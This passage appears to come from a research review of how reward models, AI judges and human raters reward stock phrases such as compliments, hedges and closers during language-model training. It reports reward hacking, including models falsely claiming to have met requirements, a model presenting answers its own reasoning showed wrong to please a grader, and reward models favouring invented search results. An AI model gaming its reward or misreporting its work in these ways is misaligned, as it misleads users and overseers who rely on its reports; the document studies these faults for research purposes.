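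An answer with either pattern scores zero, whatever its other merits. This is much harsher than removing the phrase's advantage. In the earlier worked example, subtracting 0.4 was enough to return an opener to its original 5% of answers, so removing the entire reward from an otherwise good answer should push the opener well below that level. The rule should reduce praise even if the original bonus was tiny or absent, so a fall in praise would not show that the judge had ever favored it. Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic, but they implement it as instructions to a language model, which can misclassify an answer.

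They credit the defense rubric with making training much more stable. Before they introduced it, sudden jumps in reward made further training useless. Afterwards, they could train for longer and still make progress. The finished model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, mostly of open-ended tasks, compared with 65.3 for the starting model.

Neither result isolates the effect of the defense rubric. The benchmark gain reflects the whole training program. The stability may partly reflect the move to broader tasks, because the researchers saw most of the reward hacking in the early, narrow runs and introduced the defense only when they made that move. They did not report an otherwise identical run without the rubric, or how often either pattern occurred before or after they introduced it.

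Without knowing how often praise appears across all answers, it is also hard to tell whether praise raised reward at all. Suppose 60 of the 100 highest-scoring answers open with a compliment. If 60% of all answers do, high-scoring answers are no more likely than others to contain one. If only 10% of all answers do, the association with reward is strong, although something else that accompanies the compliments might have raised the scores.

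The rubrics do suggest how praise might have raised the reward. One rubric, for creative and empathetic tasks, has a criterion for establishing "a genuine and empathetic connection" with the user and another for structure and style. A compliment might have passed for connection, and a sentence calling the response well structured might have raised its score for structure. Huang and colleagues don't say which criteria the policy exploited, so this is a guess. The reward came directly from an AI judge with a rubric, not from a person choosing between two answers.

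The case offers no evidence about disclaimers or hedges. The defense rubric doesn't cover a note telling the reader to consult a doctor unless the note praises the answer. Such phrases may have been rare among the high-scoring answers, or the researchers may have seen them and not minded.

### A model that reads during training

Huang and colleagues examined answers after a run had finished. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes an automated version that runs during training. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers. Each has a label showing whether it scored above or below the average for its prompt, so the model can compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. If it finds a suspicious pattern in answers to at least two prompts, it can propose a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new answer and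 subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each active penalty that applies.

The researchers also trained a model without the penalties, a comparison that Rubicon lacks. In counseling conversations, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the penalties, the opener spread the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect. This is good evidence that training against that reward model made the opener common. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, who may have liked "Okay" itself or may only have preferred replies that happened to begin with it. The finding also doesn't carry over to openers like "Great question!", because a bare "Okay" isn't flattery.

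The researchers point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies start that way. A rater who compares two replies to a single message can't see the repetition, so catching this sort of habit requires a reader who looks at many answers together.

### Kimi K2: rules against praise and hedges

Moonshot AI published its rules against opening compliments and self-justification in July 2025, a few weeks before the Rubicon paper appeared. The two teams singled out nearly identical patterns. This suggests that the problem was not limited to one training run, although the models may have picked up the patterns from shared training data or other common sources.

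According to *Kimi K2*, the rules enter training when the model judges its own answers to open-ended tasks, comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. The core criteria include a neutral tone, without unwarranted flattery or comments on the nature of the user's question. The stated purpose of the specific rules against opening compliments and self-justification is to eliminate reward hacking. The developers made some criteria mandatory, but the judge can weigh the others against its own preferences, so an answer that opens with a compliment could still win if the judge rated the rest of it highly.

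The developers don't describe the outputs that led them to write these rules, or report how often the model complimented users with and without the rules. A ban suggests that somebody had seen the phrase and disliked it, but a ban alone doesn't show that reward caused the model to use it. It is also weaker evidence than Rubicon's review that the phrase appeared in highly rewarded answers.

When the Kimi K2 team trained its model to follow complex instructions, it also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have met a requirement. *OPD Before RL* reports that such claims became more common during a training run with rubrics.

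The developers mention the ban on hedges and disclaimers only when discussing their rules' limitations, where they also warn about overconfident answers. They acknowledge that a hedge can reflect humility and that the judge often penalizes it as uninformative or performative. Another criterion further discourages hedging by requiring a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expects a choice.

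Three years earlier, InstructGPT's developers had the opposite worry, that their model hedged too much. They had told raters to reward humility and got a model that hedged on an easy question about a pumpkin. Blanket rules for or against hedging have the same weakness, because they treat a hedge on an easy question like a hedge on a hard one. Kimi K2 often had good reason for doubt, since it answered only 31.0% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual questions. Its developers describe overstated certainty as a potential side effect, but don't measure it, and suggest that later versions could handle uncertainty more carefully.

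### Wider searches in 2026

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study of preference training with a lie detector, also used a language model, GPT-4o, to search batches of answers for odd characters and repeated templates. In answers from Llama models, GPT-4o found "Certainly" openings and closers such as "Would you like additional information?" Nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened with "Unfortunately", went on to "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However".

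Many of these answers were truthful. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a stylistic shortcut that earned high reward regardless of content. This is plausible in training meant to encourage honesty, because "I must disclose" sounds candid whatever follows it. However, the search showed only that the model used the template, not why.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 report on the model's behavior and safety, describes a much larger search. An earlier Claude model summarized several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 considered how it might please a grader by means that strayed from what the task was for. In some of these cases, it presented an answer that its own reasoning had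 shown to be wrong.

This kind of search can catch a false claim of success, but it would probably miss "I hope this helps", because the phrase is neither surprising nor concerning. The company's separate behavioral tests aren't designed to track stock phrases either. The sycophancy measure combines excessive praise with approval of bad ideas, and another combines refusals with overly hedged answers on sensitive topics, so a model could improve on both while still opening every answer with a compliment.

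### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how a developer found the source of its models' frequent metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The same investigation would work for more typical stock phrases, such as "Great question!"

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 sounded overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses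 but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality came with instructions to be playful, which alone might have explained the goblins. To check whether training contributed, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favored the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

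Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality, where that reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to the model's other answers. The habit may also have reinforced itself, because developers reuse answers from one round of training as examples for later ones. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

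The evidence that this reward helped spread mentions of the creatures is stronger than any available for InstructGPT's hedges or Llama 3's apologies, because the company compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit through training. It then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, even if a later model mentioned goblins less, that would not show how much each change had contributed.

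The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the answers raised the reward. Two answers to the same task can differ in many ways, and those with goblins were probably more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. Only a paired test, scoring the same answer with and without the word, could show whether the word itself raised the reward.

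## Paired tests of reward models and AI judges

Researchers have tested reward models and AI judges by giving them two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature. In these tests, reward models mostly penalize hedges, while some AI judges favor flattery more than people do. There is less evidence about closers and disclaimers, but one 2026 study tests "Hope this helps!" directly.

In these tests, reward models mostly penalize hedges, while some AI judges favor flattery more than people do. There is less evidence about closers and disclaimers, but one 2026 study tests "Hope this helps!" directly.

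### How the tests work

The simplest way to make a pair is to add fixed words, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. This doesn't work for a feature like vagueness, which runs through the whole text. For those features, researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but the rewriter also makes other changes. It may drop an example, fix a typo or use its own usual phrasing, and the reward model may be responding to those changes rather than to the feature being tested.

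In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use two rewrites to control for the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. GPT-4o first rewrites the original answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions and leave out the original, so both versions contain unintended changes. The effects of these changes cancel only if the changes are alike, which is not guaranteed because one version was rewritten once and the other twice.

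The paired tests give two numbers for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority. Suppose a reward model and the majority of a human panel each prefer the flattering version in five of ten pairs, so both have a skew of 50%. If they chose the same five, miscalibration is 0%, and if the reward model chose the other five, it is 100%. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would average 50% miscalibration.

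Skew measures how often one version wins, but not by how much. A reward model that adds 0.01 to every flattering answer has a skew of 100%, yet at β = 0.1 that bonus would multiply the odds of flattery by only about 1.1. Predicting how far a phrase will spread requires the average difference in reward, which is the bonus b in the earlier formula.

### Flattery and agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions to test each of five features, which were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and what they call sycophancy. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork. The three AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people voted on each pair, with the option of a tie, and the majority decided. Most of the voters were paid participants from the United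 States and Britain, but the vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. The AI judges chose it in about 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges could therefore have introduced a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

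The 50% figure for people probably reflects indifference or disagreement. The researchers scored agreement among the three votes on each pair, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. The average for flattery was 74%, close to the 75% expected from three people flipping coins. The reward models' 41% miscalibration on flattery is therefore hard to interpret, because no model can reliably match a majority that is close to random. The gap between the AI judges and people is easier to interpret, since it depends only on how often each chose flattery overall.

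The test doesn't isolate praise, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer "more agreeable with the user", for example by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. Each question also expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A rewritten answer could agree that modern art is lazy, compliment the user for noticing, or both. One sample answer in the paper opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later mentions "your insightful question", but others may have contained only agreement. So the AI judges may have been rewarding praise, agreement or a warmer tone. They didn't run the simpler test of comparing otherwise identical answers with and without "Great question!" at the start, which would measure the effect of that opener.

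Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models favor agreement with the user. They used questions with known answers and counted, for each model, only those on which it ranked the right answer first when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The lowest figure came from a recent 8-billion-parameter model and the highest from an older, much weaker one. The test involved no compliments, so it doesn't show whether reward models favor flattering openers.

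### From training data to reward

Reward models can learn preferences from patterns in their training comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list-like structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 54.4% corresponds to a reward bonus of only 0.18, but at β = 0.05 that bonus would multiply the odds of jargon by about 34.

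Neither figure shows that people liked the feature itself, since answers with jargon may also have been more detailed. In the paired tests, where other features stayed roughly the same, people chose the answer with more jargon only 21% of the time, while the reward models chose it 48% of the time. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. This average is a poor guide to flattery, on which the reward models and people had similar skews. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn weak patterns in the data into strong preferences.

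To weaken these preferences, the researchers created extra training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

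| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery and agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The repair pushed the reward models in an unhelpful direction on flattery. They already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the new data made them choose such answers even less often. The change in miscalibration is small enough to be due to chance. A developer who wants fewer compliments might still welcome the lower skew, but would be overriding the raters rather than correcting the reward model.

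### Hedges

Assistants hedge so often that one might expect reward models to favor hedges. Most direct tests find the opposite.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence ratings to identical answers. They added an instruction to each prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 10, then appended a random number to the answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times when the dataset had marked the answer as the better of a pair. It still preferred high confidence, by 2,598 to 374, for the worse answers, where low confidence would have been more fitting.

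They also gave the better answer a low confidence rating and the worse answer a high one. ArmoRM picked the better answer in 92% of pairs without ratings, but in only 41% with these ratings. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a model trained with direct preference optimization, also favored high confidence, but less strongly. Judged by its implicit reward, it favored high confidence in about 60% of pairs of identical answers, and it picked the better answer 64% of the time when the worse one had the higher rating, down from 75%.

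A confidence number that the user asked for is not quite a hedge. The test also compares high confidence only with low, so it can't show whether high confidence raises the score or low confidence lowers it.

Fein and colleagues tested a verbal hedge by comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. They argue that a reward model capable of the task would ideally rank the answers in the same order as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from a direct right answer down to a direct wrong one.

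The reward models departed from this order in two ways. When the right answer included the hedge, they ranked it above a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. On grade-school math, the strongest of the five models, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred the hedged wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

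| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 23.1 |

The model that most often agreed with users also penalized hedges the least, so a reward model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on the other. The penalty can also depend on the type of question. AllenAI's model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, but only 6% of the time on math questions.

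### AI judges and uncertainty markers

AI judges have also marked down hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a benchmark containing answers to which GPT-4o added a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". The phrases came from the 20 of each kind that language models used most often, and people checked that the edited answers sounded natural.

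In one task, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. In another, the judge picks the correct answer from two. The table first gives results for correct answers that GPT-4 wrote, then for the choice between two answers.

| AI judge | Accepts plain right answer | With certainty | With doubt | Picks right answer, both plain | Picks right answer, only it expresses doubt |
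|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo was a partial exception. It accepted slightly more right answers when they expressed doubt, but still penalized doubt when choosing between two answers. Phrases of certainty didn't help either, and usually did a few points worse than a plain answer. This hints that the preference Leng and colleagues found may be mostly a penalty for low confidence, although they tested reward models, not prompted judges.

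The effect can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added phrases of doubt to its answers, it won 22.8%.

Nine people also graded 100 of the question-and-reference items, in three groups that each saw one version. They were right about 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of those that expressed certainty and 87.0% of those that expressed doubt. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they are checking an answer against the correct one, but the hedge might still affect which answer they said they liked better.

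These judges are old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested reward models and AI judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) includes a 500-question test of confidence. The test makes wrong answers more appealing and right answers less appealing at the same time, so it shows whether presentation can overturn a correct verdict but not how much a hedge alone hurts an answer.

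### Why assistants might hedge anyway

Different training data could explain why the reward models in the newer tests penalized hedges, while InstructGPT's developers suspected that theirs had learned to favor them. InstructGPT's developers had told their raters to reward humility, and the other models learned from other people's comparisons. Kimi K2's developers also found that their judge often penalized hedges.

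The tests also cover a narrow range of hedges. "I'm not entirely sure" before a multiple-choice answer mainly signals that the writer may not know. A hedge such as "This depends on what other medicines you take" is informative, and a reward model might well favor it. Such hedges rarely fit the questions in these tests, which each have one correct answer.

Some of what readers call hedging is vagueness, which reward models do seem to favor. "Exercise helps with weight" is vague but expresses no doubt. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. In one pair, the answers described how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The human majority preferred the answer that explained a few technical developments, while the reward model preferred a list of broad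 headings such as "Diverse Applications". An assistant trained on such a reward could become more evasive without using more hedges.

Finally, a low score doesn't guarantee that a hedge becomes rare if the reference model used it often.

### Correcting the scores

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the penalty for hedges without retraining the reward model. Just before its final step, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction before computing the reward:

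h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1%. The correction also carried over to ordinary answers. In 257 cases where it changed which answer a reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty than the ones they replaced (3.3 versus 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 10).

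The correction is imprecise, though. On math questions that the three Skywork models had ranked correctly, they preferred the direct right answer to the hedged one every time before the correction, but only 60–74% of the time afterwards. In the remaining cases, they favored an unnecessary hedge.

The same method failed for agreement. On math questions that AllenAI's model had initially got wrong, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion from the user fell from 96% to 28% after the correction. On questions it had got right, its rate of accepting a wrong suggestion rose from 76% to 89%. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information. Users are often right, so a reward model can't ignore what they say.

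The team also found that reward models prefer the styles of particular language models, a preference they expect to be hard to remove. They measured how much more likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer than the other nine were, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A stock phrase could earn reward as part of a familiar style, but this analysis was not a paired test and did not examine individual phrases.

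Leng and colleagues changed what the reward model learns about stated confidence. They made two copies of each answer in a pair, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. They then trained the reward model to score the better answer higher with the high rating and the worse answer higher with the low one. In an alternative method, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training of the policy. They first remove the confidence rating from the answer and compute the reward r. They then use

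adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the recent average and states 90% confidence gains 0.8. An answer one point below the average loses 0.8 for the same statement. High confidence therefore pays only when the reward model already likes the answer, which is not the same as the answer being correct.

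Compared with ordinary training, using the retrained reward model reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on math questions by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. These methods need confidence stated as a number, so they don't directly correct the score of an answer that begins "I might be wrong".

In a newer paper, *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) learn separate adjustments for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then apply the ones that most affect the scores on each dataset. They limit each adjustment so that the reward model doesn't lose too much accuracy. Across five reward models, average accuracy on three tests of superficial preferences rose by 7 to 18 points. Claude Sonnet 5 judged policies trained with a corrected reward model to be less wordy and less sycophantic. These results are more encouraging than the failed correction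 for agreement, but the accuracy gains combine several features, so they don't show how well the method handles flattery.

### Thanks and closers

In an early study of pleasantries, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs (2024) examined the internal activity of a reward model. The model was based on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's public human comparisons. Riggs used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable pattern. Riggs looked for features that changed the reward, switched them off, and tested short answers written by hand.

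Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised the reward, although the phrase makes no sense there. Adding an admission that the assistant was wrong and the user right also raised it. A feature for "I don't know" lowered the reward, and switching it off in one answer raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. This fits the later evidence on hedges. A commenter who searched the training data found "I don't know" somewhat more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones.

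Riggs warned against reading too much into these results. Switching off the features accounted for only part of the change in reward. The search covered only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest differences in score, out of about 155,000, and the handwritten tests were all short. The assistant probably never thanked itself in the training data, so the reward model may have been reacting to text unlike anything it had learned from. Riggs thought the model was too weak to be typical and would have been surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's reward model.

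Farewells can also score highly because of the conversation that came before them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts when a user of Meta's assistant will react to a message with "love". Its highest-scoring answers often included a goodbye. But users tended to leave this reaction on messages that ended a conversation on a positive note, so they may have been pleased with the whole conversation. Separating the effect of the goodbye from that of the conversation would take a paired test.

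Extra words can also lower a score. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model that scores an answer as it unfolds gave "Rome" a higher final reward than "It is Rome" for a question about the capital of Italy. The score dipped during "It is" and recovered at "Rome". This is only one question with a one-word answer, and "It is" is not a flattering opener.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did run a paired test of a closer. They studied Skywork-Llama-8B, the same reward model that strongly penalized hedges in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Their search for unwanted preferences had four steps:

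1. A language model read answers and their rewards, and proposed features that were common in high-scoring answers.
2. Another model made minimal edits to produce versions with and without each feature. The reward model scored both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between them as a stand-in for human judgment.
3. The researchers kept the features that the reward model liked most and Claude liked least, had a language model propose variations, and repeated the test.
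4. They checked the survivors on new questions, with three different models doing the editing and a statistical correction for the number of features tried.

After a final check by hand, 17 features remained, from 7 of the 20 topics searched. Four of them resemble stock phrases.

| Feature | Type of question |
|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging |
| Opens with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | The assistant's political opinions |
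| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Belief in a conspiracy theory |
| Claims to have run a search and reports the findings | Invented events |

In the check on new questions, the reward model favored each of these, while Claude disfavored them all. Ten of the 17 features then passed a stricter test on another set of questions. Since seven did not, passing the earlier check is only moderate evidence that the reward model and Claude disagree about a given phrase.

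The mental health suggestion is the closest of the four to a disclaimer, but it is advice for a particular situation rather than a routine "consult a doctor". The "As an AI" opener is more like a claim of success, because it presents the answer as reliable instead of limiting its use. The claim to have run a search also presents the answer as reliable, but the reported findings are false when the event never happened. Wang and colleagues also found that this reward model gave an average of 2.5 extra points for invented details about such events.

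The search looked for features that the reward model favored and Claude didn't, so it would have missed any closer that the reward model penalized. Preferences also varied by topic. The reward model favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of questions, so a preference for "Hope this helps!" after Python code may not extend to answers about grief.

Some of this reward model's preferences probably don't reflect anyone's taste. It scored answers about politics an average of 0.41 points higher when they had three spaces between words, about the same as the bonus for "Great question!" in the earlier worked example. A preference for "Hope this helps!" could be a similar accident, or the model could have learned it from people who like friendly endings. Claude's dislike of the phrase doesn't show which explanation is right, because an AI judge's preferences may differ from people's,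 as they did for flattery.

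## What human raters choose

In the studies so far, people seem to slightly disfavor hedges and slightly favor agreement, and users of one popular comparison site lean toward a warm tone. Some of these preferences reverse from one dataset to another. None of the studies below tests whether people choose an answer because it contains "Great question!", "consult a doctor", "I hope this helps" or "I have double-checked this".

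The evidence comes from three kinds of source, which differ in how well they can establish cause:

- Preference datasets record which answer a rater picked. Two answers to the same prompt differ in many ways, so a researcher can learn that hedged answers lose more often, but not whether the hedge made them lose.
- Experiments vary the wording and then ask people to choose or rate. If nothing else changes with the wording, any difference in the results must come from it. In practice, something else usually does change.
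- Votes on public comparison sites come from people who ask their own questions and use their own standards. They are a good guide to what users like, but the answers usually come from different models, and a model with a warmer tone may also give better answers.

### Hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty. One was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. Another was synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so a hedged text won about 47% of the time. Expressions of certainty were also less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). In head-to-head comparisons, raters preferred plain text to text with either kind of expression, and certainty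 to doubt, each time by 8 or 9%. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than toward certainty.

Even a preference this small could matter in training. A 47% win rate corresponds to a penalty of about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 cuts the odds of a hedge by about two-thirds.

A reward model trained on these datasets seems to have turned the raters' mild preference for plain replies into a strong one. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03 and replies that expressed doubt an average of −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 5.9-point gap means that a rater would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the raters is rough, because the test replies were short openings such as "I think it's", unlike most of the text in the datasets.

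The raters may have been judging accuracy rather than hedging. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, language models answered multiple-choice questions and expressed their confidence in words. Answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53%, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more of the hedged answers.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

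| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers counted the most. Even if every error they reported was real, crowdworkers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the user's request.

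The sample is small, with 300 answers spread over five sets of instructions. That leaves about 60 answers per set, so each of the researchers' percentages rests on roughly 6 to 15 errors. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

A different group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 and gave cautious answers the lowest scores. Across all the answers, ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't show that people like assertive wording for its own sake. But if raters miss errors in confident answers, their choices will train a reward model to favor confidence even when it is misplaced.

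Hedges can still help people decide whether to rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States obscure questions about capital cities, along with the first words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on about 90% of the answers that began with certainty and about 10% of those that began with doubt. They also relied on about 90% of plain answers, apparently taking the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

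In a second version, the system hedged only when it was wrong, and another group saw its full answers and earned points for relying on correct ones. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones. An answer can therefore lose votes in a preference dataset because of a hedge that would help its reader avoid a mistake.

Those studies used models that are now several generations old. A newer analysis covers more datasets and finds that the penalty for hedges is far from universal. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, didn't decide in advance which features to look for. Their method had three steps:

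1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Riggs used to examine a reward model, on the differences between paired answers. It learned 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
2. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept the descriptions that matched new examples well enough.
3. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

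They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so accuracy should matter less here than in the earlier counts.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit (users voting on replies by other people) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
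| PRISM (annotators discussing contentious topics) | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

The HH-RLHF result agrees with the earlier bias against doubt, but the feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so raters may have objected only to the lack of an answer. A direct answer can include "I might be wrong" without deflecting. In PRISM, annotators disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give any. They seem to have wanted a substantive answer that left room for other views, which is reasonable on abortion or religion. A developer who banned hedges because of the HH-RLHF result would probably make answers to PRISM's questions worse.

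### Agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for features that predict human choices in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. For each feature, a pair received +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted this model:

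P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Here φ is the pair's value for a feature, and α is the feature's weight. The formula is Bradley-Terry again, with the difference in reward written as a sum over features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore seem to capture most of what that reward model had learned.

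Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature moved an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. That shift is equivalent to a reward bonus of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a feature appearing by about 11.

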